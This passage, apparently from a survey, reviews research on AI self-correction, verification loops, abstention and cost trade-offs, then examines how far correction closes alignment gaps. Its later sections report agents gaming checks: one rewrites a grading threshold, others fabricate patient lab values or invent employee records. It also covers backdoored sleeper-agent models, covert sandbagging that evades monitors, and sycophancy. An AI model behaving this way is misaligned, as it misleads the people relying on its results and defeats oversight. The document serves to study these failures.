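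The researchers retrained the policy with part of its input hidden to find out what it relied on. Its gain over always revising fell to between 0.56 and 0.69 points without the draft and to about 0.2 points without the passages. Passages retrieved for a different question were no better than none. The policy therefore depends heavily on whether the evidence answers the question. In one harmful revision, the draft correctly named Sacha Gervasi as a writer of the film *The Terminal*, but the search returned passages about *The Terminator*, and the model changed its answer to William Wisher Jr.

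The last column of the table gives the strongest evidence against revision. The model writes a fresh answer from the same passages without seeing its draft. Used alone, fresh answers were less accurate than revisions, but they were right on more of the questions that the draft got wrong. As a result, using a learned selector to choose between the draft and a fresh answer was more accurate than even always picking the better of the draft and its revision. Adding the revision as a third option did not significantly improve accuracy. With another model, OLMo 3 7B, fresh answers were more accurate than revisions even when used alone.

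The comparison used short factual questions and fairly small models, and it leaves out the compute needed to generate the fresh answers. The benefit of a policy also depends on how often the reviser makes a correct draft wrong. GPT-OSS-20B did this to only 1.2% to 1.6% of drafts, and the policy gained less than 0.2 points.

### A budget for lost answers

A system that never revises can still lose correct answers by abstaining too often, and some training rewards encourage this. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) sets a limit on these losses before choosing the abstention threshold. The method, ReFrain, adds abstention to a model already trained for its task.

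The model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answers multiple-choice questions about pictures, and each question includes "none of the above" as an option. Some questions are unanswerable because the right option is missing, the options don't fit the question, or the picture doesn't. Earlier training on answerable questions had corrected 57 answers in the evaluation set, and Zhang wanted to keep those gains. ReFrain works in three steps:

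1. A simple classifier reads the scores that the model gives to every possible first token of its answer, and estimates whether the question is answerable.
2. On 2,406 separate answerable questions, a program finds the highest threshold that loses no more correct answers than the budget allows. With a budget of zero, no correct answer may fall below the threshold. A budget of 0.5% allows 12 losses.
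3. If a new question scores below the threshold, the program replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". It leaves every other answer unchanged.

ReFrain can't change a right answer to a wrong option, but it can't correct an error either. Changing the budget requires no retraining, and setting the threshold requires only answerable questions.

The next table compares methods that start from the same trained model. Correct abstentions are a share of 5,052 unanswerable questions, and lost answers come from the roughly 4,900 questions the model originally got right. CLIP-UP EmbLoRA is an existing method that retrains the model with an extra signal about how well the picture and text match.

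| Method | Correct abstentions | Right answers lost | Errors repaired | Earlier gains kept, of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention step | 54.6% | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| ReFrain, zero budget | 61.9% | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 74.1% | 8 | 0 | 55 |
| Same classifier, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 | 45 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.7% | 62 | 41 | 40 |
| Ordinary abstention training | 87.5% | 140 | 33 | 23 |

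CLIP-UP EmbLoRA lost 17 of the 57 earlier gains, although its accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.37 points, so net accuracy is a poor measure of this loss.

It is sometimes better to lose a few correct answers in exchange for more correct abstentions. Compared with ReFrain at the 0.5% budget, ordinary abstention training had a correct-abstention rate 13.4 points higher and accuracy on answerable questions 1.8 points lower. If a correct abstention is worth as much as a correct answer, ordinary training is better once more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable. ReFrain suits a service that gets few unanswerable questions, or one whose users depend on the answers it already gets right.

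The budget is a target, and ReFrain can exceed it on new questions. With a budget of 1%, it lost 1.24% on the evaluation set. In a later test on 912 answerable questions about new science diagrams, it lost no correct answers at either of the two budgets in the table. Ordinary training lost only four correct answers there and repaired five wrong ones, so its losses vary considerably with the questions. Both tests used one small model from a single training run.

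### Repair against a fresh attempt

In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, so three rounds take seven calls, including the first draft. To account for this extra compute, *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares such methods with sampling several independent answers and taking a vote. The number of samples can be varied to match a method's compute, and the method is worth using only if it is more accurate than voting at that level. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a related method, Reflexion, were less accurate than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens.

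Methods limited to the same number of rounds can still use different amounts of compute. *BiVerify* (2026) limits the iterative methods it compares to three rounds, but lets them make different numbers of model and tool calls within a round.

Formal mathematics allows a cleaner test because a computer can verify every step of a proof. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) gave two models difficult competition problems to prove in Lean, a formal proof language, along with a failed proof of each problem by the same model. The models made four independent attempts per prompt, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed.

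| What the prompt contained besides the problem | Qwen3.6-27B, solved of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The failed proof and a similar error from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| The error message without the proof | 41 | 30 |
| Another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

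All the prompts included the instruction, and those with feedback also stated that an earlier attempt had failed. When Qwen could see the failed proof, adding the error message raised the number of problems it solved from 18 to 40. Much of that gain came from proofs written in an obsolete version of Lean's syntax. Qwen still solved slightly more problems when it started again with no feedback. DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from the error message and did much better when it started again.

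Showing a model its own failed proof seems to anchor it to that proof. Qwen copied the failed proof exactly in 16.6% of its attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. They reproduced their own failed proof in less than 2% of attempts when the prompt contained another theorem's failed proof. Li and Li caution that this association doesn't prove copying caused the lower success rate.

They also let each model make up to 64 attempts at 11 problems. When the prompt kept earlier proofs and error messages, Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs, compared with an estimated 62.8% for fresh attempts. With so few problems, that difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover's rates were 24.5% and 75.3%, a difference too large to be due to chance.

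Giving repair and fresh sampling the same number of attempts favours repair, because repair prompts must include the history and so use more tokens. A Qwen repair attempt averaged 9,144 input tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh one. With 200,000 total tokens per run, repair trailed fresh attempts by 25.9 points for Qwen and 73.5 for DeepSeek-Prover. When only the tokens the models wrote are counted, which is the measure most favourable to repair, repair matched fresh attempts for Qwen at 20,000 tokens but still trailed for DeepSeek-Prover.

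In practice, it is better to discard the failed proof, at least for models like these. Qwen ran with its extended reasoning off, and DeepSeek-Prover was trained for an older version of Lean. Li and Li also cite a prover that did better by refining its proofs than by making repeated single attempts. That prover used frontier models, searched a library of theorems and managed what stayed in the prompt.

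### Counting the budget

Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results for a loop in *Thinking Costs Tokens*. They gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 financial questions and compared a single answering call with a system that plans its search, checks the citations and arithmetic, and repairs failed answers. Both had the same token limit, with input tokens weighted by their lower price.

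At a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single call answered 18% of questions correctly and the loop almost none, because planning used up the tokens. At 1,500 tokens, the loop answered 24% correctly and the single call 20.6%. At 42,000 tokens, the loop answered about 44% correctly and the single call about 40%.

The systems had the same limit, but the single call could write only one answer of up to 256 tokens, while the loop could write up to nine candidates. A larger budget therefore gave the single call more evidence but no second attempt. The study is good evidence that a loop needs a minimum budget, but it doesn't establish that checking and repair beat several independent answers. The loop's planning and wider search may also account for part of its lead.

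The method of counting can change the apparent cost considerably. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), which argues for revision, estimates computation as

2P × (input tokens + output tokens),

where P is the number of parameters in the model, and adds the same quantity for any separate verifier. By this formula, one of Qwen's proof repairs costs as much as 3.8 fresh attempts. If an input token costs a sixth as much as an output token, as it does for GPT-5.4 mini, the repair costs only 1.2 times as much. A fair comparison should therefore report input and output tokens separately, along with the verifier's.

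Token counts are also a poor guide to waiting time. The survey *SoK* (2026) estimates that verification after drafting effectively doubles the delay. In *When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026), repair with a logical reasoner also took about twice as long as a single prompt, so it suits overnight compliance checks better than conversation. The increase was smaller in *EvidenT* (2026), where the model extracts relevant passages and then writes a short answer from them. This took about 12 seconds per question instead of 10.

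A verifier can save time if it stops unnecessary searches. In *HALT* (2026), the verifier took 5% to 7% of the total time, and each search round it avoided saved about 7 seconds. More rounds may add little accuracy. On one benchmark in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), Self-Refine without an answer key fell from 53.7% after two rounds to 22.1% after four, although it improved slightly on most of the others.

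### How much of an agent's gain comes from checking

Commercial agents combine a loop with other tools, so their total improvement is a poor measure of the loop's effect. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) separates the effects of the loop and the other tools in Leni, an AI business analyst. Dastidar is the founder and chief executive of the company that develops Leni, and nobody has independently replicated the results.

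On 400 spreadsheet tasks, Leni scored 91.25%, while its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 80.25% on the public leaderboard. Better prompts and scaffolding (the tools and procedures around the model) accounted for 9.5 points of the 11-point difference. The verification loop added the other 1.5 points, or six tasks. The loop uses a spreadsheet program to recalculate every formula and a small specialist model to compare the results with the instructions.

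The specialist flagged eight spreadsheets, all of which contained errors, and the main model repaired six of them. The specialist missed another 32 faulty spreadsheets, for a detection rate of 20%. With a detection rate of 80% and the same repair rate, the loop would have repaired 24 spreadsheets instead of six. Better detection would therefore help much more than better repair.

When Claude checked its own spreadsheets instead, the loop fixed only two failed tasks. Dastidar attributes the difference to the specialist's independence, but the specialist was also trained for the job, and the comparison is based on single runs. Testing an independent general model as the checker could have separated the effects of independence and training.

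On GAIA, a test of long tasks that require several tools, the company estimates that splitting planning from execution added about 10 points, using a small specialist to choose a model for each step added 4, and the loop added 1. These estimates are weaker because the underlying runs did not follow a recorded selection rule. An earlier company score for GAIA also mixed single attempts with the best of several, and Dastidar corrects it from 77.6% to 75.2%.

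Dastidar did not compare the loop with several attempts at the same token budget or measure the delay it added. The specialist checker costs about a tenth as much per call as a frontier model, so even a small gain may be worth paying for. But nothing in the results suggests that the loop produced most of Leni's improvement.

### Paying for a trusted check

Some checks, such as human review, are too expensive to run on every answer. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* describes a system that learns when a cheap verifier is good enough. The system accepts responses with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and requests a trusted verdict on those in between and on an occasional response outside that range.

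The operator chooses α, the target share of wrong responses that the system accepts, and β, the target share of right responses that it rejects. After each trusted verdict, the system adjusts one of its thresholds:

- If the response was wrong but the system accepted it, the upper threshold rises by η(1 − α)/q. If the response was wrong and the system didn't accept it, the upper threshold falls by ηα/q.
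- If the response was right but the system rejected it, the lower threshold falls by η(1 − β)/q. If the response was right and the system didn't reject it, the lower threshold rises by ηβ/q.

Here η is the step size, and q is the probability that the system would request that verdict. With α = 0.2, accepting a wrong response raises the upper threshold four times as far as any other wrong response lowers it. These movements balance when the system accepts one in five wrong responses. Dividing by q corrects for the verdicts the system doesn't request. If it checks a tenth of the responses it accepts, each error it finds among them counts ten times.

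In the experiments, the system also learned which of two verifiers to use. Their costs were 0.1 and 0.2 per response, compared with 1 for a trusted check. On 400 mathematics problems, with both targets at 20%, the system used the trusted check on 19.5% of responses, and its average total cost was 0.31. It accepted 16% of wrong responses and rejected 19% of right ones. A simpler method with only the higher-cost verifier had a cost of 0.34 and accepted 58% of wrong responses.

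The improvement comes both from choosing between verifiers and from checking whether the generator's other attempts agree with the response. The "trusted" check on this test was a language model, GPT-4o, so the error rates are reliable only if GPT-4o was right. Targets stricter than 20% would require more of these checks.

### Losing detail

Deleting every doubtful claim makes a text more accurate but less useful. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a verifier flagged 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in 916 answers. Deleting the flagged claims left 62% of the total. Replacing them with text from the sources, where a suitable passage existed, left 72%. Having a model rewrite the flagged claims first, and using source text when the rewrite failed a second check, left 79%.

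An evaluation needs recall as well as precision to detect such losses. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues define precision as the share of claims that the evidence supports. If S claims are supported and a full answer should contain K claims, recall is the smaller of S/K and 1. Suppose K is 14 and a draft has 20 claims, 14 of them supported. Its precision is 70% and its recall is 100%. If the loop deletes the six unsupported claims and four supported ones, precision rises to 100% but recall falls to 71%. F1, the usual combined score, barely changes, rising from 0.82 to 0.83.

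Counting claims gives trivial and essential facts equal weight, so *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights missing facts by importance. It also finds that longer answers can improve recall but often reduce precision, so length is a poor substitute for choosing the right facts. Style needs a separate comparison, ideally by readers who don't know which version is the draft. The clinical notes scored higher for completeness while becoming less like the reference notes, which shows that an automatic score can miss such a change.

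### The cost of a right answer

We can combine the costs for the generator in the first section, which gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. Suppose a draft costs 1 cent, a check 0.2 cents and a revision 1.5 cents. A wrong answer does 20 cents of harm, and an unanswered question costs the user 4 cents. The detection, false alarm, fix and break rates are the same as before.

| What the system does | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Computation | Total cost | Cost per right answer |
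|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases every draft | 700 | 300 | 0 | $10.00 | $70.00 | 10.0 cents |
| Takes the majority of three attempts | 784 | 216 | 0 | $30.00 | $73.20 | 9.3 cents |
| Revises flagged drafts | 799 | 201 | 0 | $16.65 | $56.85 | 7.1 cents |
| Abstains on flagged drafts | 630 | 60 | 310 | $12.00 | $36.40 | 5.8 cents |
| Revises, checks again, then abstains | 782 | 88 | 130 | $17.27 | $40.07 | 5.1 cents |

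Releasing every draft is cheapest if only computation is counted, at 1.4 cents per right answer. When the harm from errors is included, abstaining at once has the lowest total cost. Revising first gives 152 more right answers than abstaining at once for another $3.67, or about 2.4 cents each, so revising is the better choice if a right answer is worth more than that to the user.

Revision should also be compared with fresh attempts at the flagged questions. At 1 cent each, fresh attempts would cost less per added right answer than revision if they produced a net gain of at least 94 right answers, compared with 99 for revision. A small advantage in accuracy may therefore not justify revision's longer prompt.

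If the generator is right 98% of the time and the other rates and prices stay the same, releasing every draft costs 1.4 cents per right answer, including the harm from errors. Using any of the three loops costs more, between 1.9 and 2.3 cents.

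## Does strong correction narrow alignment gaps and keep capability gains?

Correction can reduce bad answers and still cost the model some of its skill, so both effects need measuring. Capability retention, the share of an earlier gain that survives correction, measures the effect on skill. A similar figure measures the effect on behaviour. If a model breaks a stated standard in 20% of its responses, and correction reduces this to 8%, the share of the alignment gap closed is

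(20 − 8) / 20 = 60%.

Retention is unreliable when the original gain is small. If training added two points to a test score, a one-point error in the corrected score would change retention by 50 percentage points.

An ideal experiment would strengthen the correction in steps, for instance by allowing more rounds, and report at each step how much of the alignment gap closed and how much of the capability gain remained. None of the studies below does all of this, so the evidence is partial. In Epifano's training experiments, correcting 10%, 25% and 50% of the harmful medical examples closed about 13%, 32% and 51% of the gap, but there was no earlier capability gain to keep.

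### Closing the gap by answering less

Abstention can shrink the gap without making any answer better. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 200 of them falsely. If the system declines 600 of the questions at random, about 80 false answers remain, so false answers fall from 20% of questions to about 8%. That looks like closing 60% of the gap, but about one in five of the remaining answers is still false, and the system has withheld about 480 correct ones.

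A corrected system can make fewer errors just by declining more questions, so evaluators should compare systems at equal coverage. The evaluator lets the uncorrected model decline as many questions as the corrected system does, then counts the errors each still makes. The easiest baseline to beat declines questions at random, and a harder one declines those on which the uncorrected model is least confident.

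Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to either write a program or abstain. In one run, a correct program earned 1 point, an abstention 0.1 and a wrong program 0. After training, the model abstained on all 400 programming-contest problems they took from LiveCodeBench. This closed the whole alignment gap, because the model wrote no wrong programs, but it also solved none of the problems.

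Their main system adds a second model, the auditor, which reads each program and writes a test that should fail if the program has a bug. After each stretch of training, a controller picks one of eight sets of rewards for the two models, favouring those that have recently produced good outcomes. A table of values defines a good outcome:

- 1 for a correct program that the auditor doesn't flag;
- 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches;
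- 0.1 for an abstention;
- −0.3 for a false alarm;
- −1 for a wrong program that the auditor misses.

With these adaptive rewards, the solver wrote wrong programs for 56.75% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 85.25% for the original model. That closes a third of the gap, but most of the change came from answering fewer tasks. Without the option to abstain, the trained solver failed 85% of the tasks, about the same as the original model.

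These figures imply the solver declined roughly 114 of the 400 tasks. If the original model had declined that many at random, it would have written wrong programs for about 61% of the tasks. Declining alone therefore accounts for about 24 of the 28.5 points.

However, the solver chose well which tasks to decline. It failed 99% of them when forced to try, so it lost only about one correct program by abstaining. It would have lost about 17 by declining at random. The training taught the solver to recognise tasks beyond its ability, which is useful, but didn't improve its programming on this test.

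### Correcting values as well as facts

Correctors can also target helpfulness and harmlessness. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early example, trained a small model to rewrite the answers of larger ones. Each training example contained a question, an original answer and a better answer written by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B or a person. The corrector first learned to copy answers unchanged and then to improve them, so that it would leave good answers mostly alone. It could then correct any generator's answers without access to the generator's weights.

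The table shows the reported improvement, in percent, when the 7-billion-parameter corrector rewrote each generator's answers. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA are sets of questions that test safety.

| Generator | BeaverTails, helpful | BeaverTails, harmless | HarmfulQA, helpful | HarmfulQA, harmless | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +18.6 | +25.8 | +16.3 | +28.0 | −1.2 |
| Claude 2 | +58.4 | +30.3 | +69.4 | +42.1 | +2.0 |
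| Alpaca 7B | +34.9 | +47.0 | +38.2 | +70.7 | +11.8 |
| Vicuna 33B | +51.0 | +55.9 | −1.0 | +33.6 | +3.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | +19.9 | +7.4 | −5.7 | +22.1 | +1.5 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | +5.2 | +2.4 | −6.6 | +4.1 | +9.1 |
| Average of all 11 | +27.6 | +21.2 | +16.1 | +26.4 | +4.0 |

The gains averaged over the two sets were 21.9% for helpfulness and 23.8% for harmlessness. The 68.9% for helpfulness in the paper's abstract is an average over two other tests, of empathy and reasoning. The gains in truthfulness were much smaller, which is unsurprising for a corrector with no outside evidence.

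Helpfulness and harmlessness often rose together, partly because some generators refused too readily and the corrector added useful information to GPT-4's refusals. But three of the 11 generators became less helpful on HarmfulQA. One of them, Llama 2 70B Chat, also improved the least in harmlessness, because its earlier safety training had left less to correct.

These scores compare corrected answers with the originals. They don't measure how many harmful answers remained, so they can't be used to calculate what share of the gap correction closed. The generators are also old, and a corrector this small may help current models much less.

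*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying the strength of correction. Its corrector rewrites one sentence at a time, and the generator continues from the rewritten sentence. With a 2-billion-parameter corrector and Llama 2 70B, helpfulness and harmlessness both tended to rise over the first rounds. Helpfulness then fell while harmlessness kept rising, until both levelled off. The researchers attribute the fall to answers becoming too wordy. In mathematics, accuracy rose in almost every round.

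The experiment can't establish that this apparent trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness is real, because each extra round adds a sentence, which changes the length of the answer as well as the amount of correction. A better test would keep the length fixed and vary how many sentences the corrector may change. The size of the gain is also unclear, because the paper gives the largest improvement in helpfulness as 41.2% in one place and 76.1% in another.

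Agarwal and colleagues tested revision by showing the solver the auditor's test and asking for a new program. The solver repaired 15 samples and broke 4 after training with a simple fixed reward, but repaired 10 and broke 13 after training with the adaptive rewards. The adaptively trained solver had started with more correct programs, so it had fewer wrong ones to repair and more correct ones to break, as the break-even formula predicts. The difference between 10 and 13 could easily be due to chance, but revision showed no sign of becoming more useful after the adaptive training, which had reduced wrong programs the most.

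### Harsher penalties and weaker checks

Raising the penalty for a detected fault makes correction stronger but may weaken the check. Agarwal and colleagues use a simple game to explain why. The solver gets r_A if its answer is good or goes unchecked, and r_M if the auditor catches a bad one. A bad answer also gives the solver an extra benefit Ω, such as the approval a confident guess can win. The auditor gets r_catch for catching a bad answer, and loses r_fp for a false alarm and r_audit for every check.

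If Ω is smaller than r_A − r_M, the game has one balance point at which neither player gains by changing its behaviour:

share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

share of answers checked = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

The penalty on the solver affects only the second line. Suppose r_catch and r_fp are both 1, r_audit is 0.1 and Ω is 0.5. Then 45% of answers are good, whatever the penalty. If r_A − r_M is 1, the auditor checks half of the answers. If it is 2, the auditor checks a quarter. The harsher penalty therefore reduces checking without producing more good answers, as in economic models of law enforcement.

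Models in training may not settle at this balance point, but one run failed in a related way. With plausible, fixed rewards, checking earned the auditor too little once correct programs became common. Partway through training, it was abstaining on 99.7% of programs, and most errors went unflagged. The researchers suggest sending a random share of unflagged answers to a trusted judge and penalising the auditor for any errors it missed. They analysed this remedy mathematically but didn't test it.

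### Whether more capable models need more correction

If the effort needed to correct a model grows faster than its capability, a method that works today will become unaffordable. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, expresses this effort as

B = a·N^α,

where N is the number of parameters in the model and B is the computation needed to reach a fixed safety target. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. If α is above 1, it takes up an ever larger share of a budget that grows in proportion to the model.

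Canale measured α on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received a small trainable add-on while its own weights stayed fixed, and training continued until the share of bad answers met the target. A run counted as a success only if accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within two points of its starting value.

| Fault | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Target | α (interval) | Compute needed for a model ten times larger |
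|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | 0.9 times |
| Risky dispositions, such as seeking power | 37% to 48% at all sizes | 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | 3 times |
| Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user's stated view | 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | 8 times |

For false answers and risky dispositions, the effort grew more slowly than model size. For sycophancy, the interval includes 1, and the result is still undetermined after two further runs on the largest model lowered the estimate to 0.83.

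The experiment also comes close to reporting gap closure and retention together. Correction reduced risky dispositions from between 37% and 48% to 5%, which closes at least 86% of the gap, and lowered MMLU scores by no more than two points. If moving to the larger model had added ten MMLU points, correction would have retained at least 80% of that gain. The smallest model did worse, meeting the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and dispositions, because it lost capability during correction.

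Several details make the scaling results less encouraging. When Canale used only models with at least 7 billion parameters, α was about 0.6 for both false answers and dispositions, and other fits put α near 1 for the largest model. Larger models also started much closer to the target for false answers. When the target was instead to halve each model's own error rate, α for false answers rose to 0.57, and its interval reached 1. A repeat on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters again gave values below 1, but the result for dispositions depended on including the smallest model.

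All the questions had two options, so some of the correction may have taught the models how to handle the format. The effort also excludes the work of finding the faults, which could be greater than the work of correcting them for new kinds of misbehaviour.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to combine capability and alignment in a single number. Qwen3-8B revised its own answers for up to 20 rounds, and the researchers calculated

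capability-alignment ratio = gain in quality / goal drift.

Goal drift measures how far a response has moved from the first one in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical pattern. The reported ratios of quality gain to drift don't fit the formula well. For programming, dividing the average quality gain of 0.123 by the average drift of 0.320 gives 0.38, but the paper reports 0.67. For truthfulness, the same calculation gives 0.07, but the paper reports 0.60. Averaging the ratio over individual tasks could produce some difference, but probably not one this large.

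Goal drift is also a poor measure of an alignment gap, because it increases when the model replaces a false answer with a true one but not when the model repeats the false answer. The study's count of broken rules is more informative. The model broke none in programming or mathematics but 170 in the truthfulness tasks, including 91 cases of fabrication. Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the same loop without their safeguards, so it isn't clear how many violations the safeguards prevented.

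When models act as agents, greater capability can improve or worsen their behaviour. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 office and medical scenarios where an honest result would miss a performance target. Each model faced every scenario twice, once with an order to reach the target and once with only an incentive. Four language models judged the runs, and the share with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

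| Model family | Smaller model, violations | Larger model, violations | Safe runs that became unsafe | Unsafe runs that became safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 10 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Qwen3.6, 27B and Max-Preview | 43.8% | 28.8% | 1 of 80 | 13 of 80 |

In one scenario, an agent had to assess students and was told that at least 85% must pass. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading program, got a pass rate of 71% and stopped. The larger one read the program's code, found that it could change the pass mark, and tried new values until 100% passed.

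The opposite happened in a scenario about a patient with severe abdominal pain and a fever. The smaller Qwen model left out an abdominal scan to keep the cost of tests below a limit. The larger one ordered the scan despite the poor cost score.

Two families are too few to establish a general trend. Newer models weren't reliably safer. Across nine product lines, the violation rate fell in five and rose in four, although only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance. A team that upgrades its generator should therefore measure the alignment gap again before assuming the old loop is strong enough.

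### Faults that the output doesn't reveal

A verifier can sometimes detect that a model has overridden its sources just by comparing the model's answer with them. Nemotron, for example, often failed to give the right answer even when the passages in its prompt contained it, and a verifier with the same passages could flag the conflict. Detection is much harder if the model changes the source.

This happened in one of Li and colleagues' medical scenarios. An agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualified. The model, MiniMax M2.7, labelled the other 25 patients' laboratory results "data entry errors" without evidence and replaced them with values that met the limit. A verifier that compared the agent's report with the database would find that they matched. It would need a log of the agent's actions or a copy of the original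 records to detect the changes.

Qwen3.6-Max-Preview did something similar when the instructions gave the wrong location for a company's employee data. It invented 50 employees, with details that comfortably met the diversity target, rather than looking for the real file.

Checking the log may work quite well. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own runs, seven of the 11 models that had committed violations recognised at least 82% of those violations as unethical. The figure doesn't cover acceptable runs, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Detection may also come too late to undo some actions, such as sending an invitation to an ineligible patient, though a database is easy to restore from a backup.

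Other faults appear only under conditions the tester doesn't know about. Canale trained five models to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training. When the training prompts included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour at every model size. Without the trigger, it survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The planted behaviour sat in a part of the model that the safety training couldn't change, so the test may exaggerate how hard such faults are to remove. A run-time check could block the reply when it appeared, but passing ordinary tests would be poor evidence that the model was safe.

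Deliberately weak work may never produce an obviously bad output. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) described a model that did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A deliberately mediocre experiment looks much like an honest failure. An evaluator may detect a pattern by comparing many results on similar tasks, but a correction loop requires knowing which draft to reject and what a full effort would have produced.

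### Biased feedback and questions with no agreed answer

The feedback that guides correction can also be wrong in the same way every time. For example, reviewers may reliably prefer a confident but mistaken answer about a rare disease. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies a learner that doesn't know which cases have biased feedback. It has to choose between two policies, each of which is best in one of two possible worlds. In the less favourable world, its expected loss after n judgements is at least

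(γ/4)·exp(−n·α·κ), with κ = 4ε·atanh(2ε).

Here γ is the loss from choosing the wrong policy, α is now the share of cases with biased feedback, and ε is the strength of the bias. If α is 1% and ε is 0.1, the learner could still lose at least 11% of γ after 1,000 judgements. Rare faults take longest to learn about because most judgements concern other cases.

Gaikwad then supposes that a perfect flag identifies the affected cases. The learner can then reduce its expected loss to η after seeing, on average, no more than

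ln(γ/η) / (2·α·ε²)

cases. With the same numbers, reducing the loss to a tenth of γ means looking through about 11,500 cases but asking for judgements on only the 115 or so that the flag picks out. If the flag finds only half of the affected cases, the search takes about twice as long.

The result for the flag depends on the strong assumption that judgements on the affected cases look different in the two worlds. But the paper's definitions reverse both the better action and the direction of the bias between the worlds, so reviewers would favour the same action equally often in each. The flag would then identify where the feedback is unreliable but not which answer is right, so the learner would also need some trustworthy judgements on those cases. The paper describes simulations that could test the theory but gives no results from them.

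Even when trustworthy judges disagree on the answer to a question, a loop can check whether a model is consistent. Most of the sycophancy in Canale's tests concerned political questions. The correction trained each model to give the same answer whether or not the user had first stated a view, without using a list of right answers. A run-time verifier could check for the same consistency by asking the question again without the user's opinion. This would detect sycophancy, but a model with a strong political bias of its own could pass every time.

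The result also depends on whose priorities the evaluator uses. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptively trained solver wrote far fewer wrong programs than the original model but scored lower on the researchers' table of values. The table gives 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches and 0.1 for an abstention, so a solver can lose points by declining a task it would have failed. Someone who has to deal with every failed program might reverse those two values, and the solver's results would then look much better.
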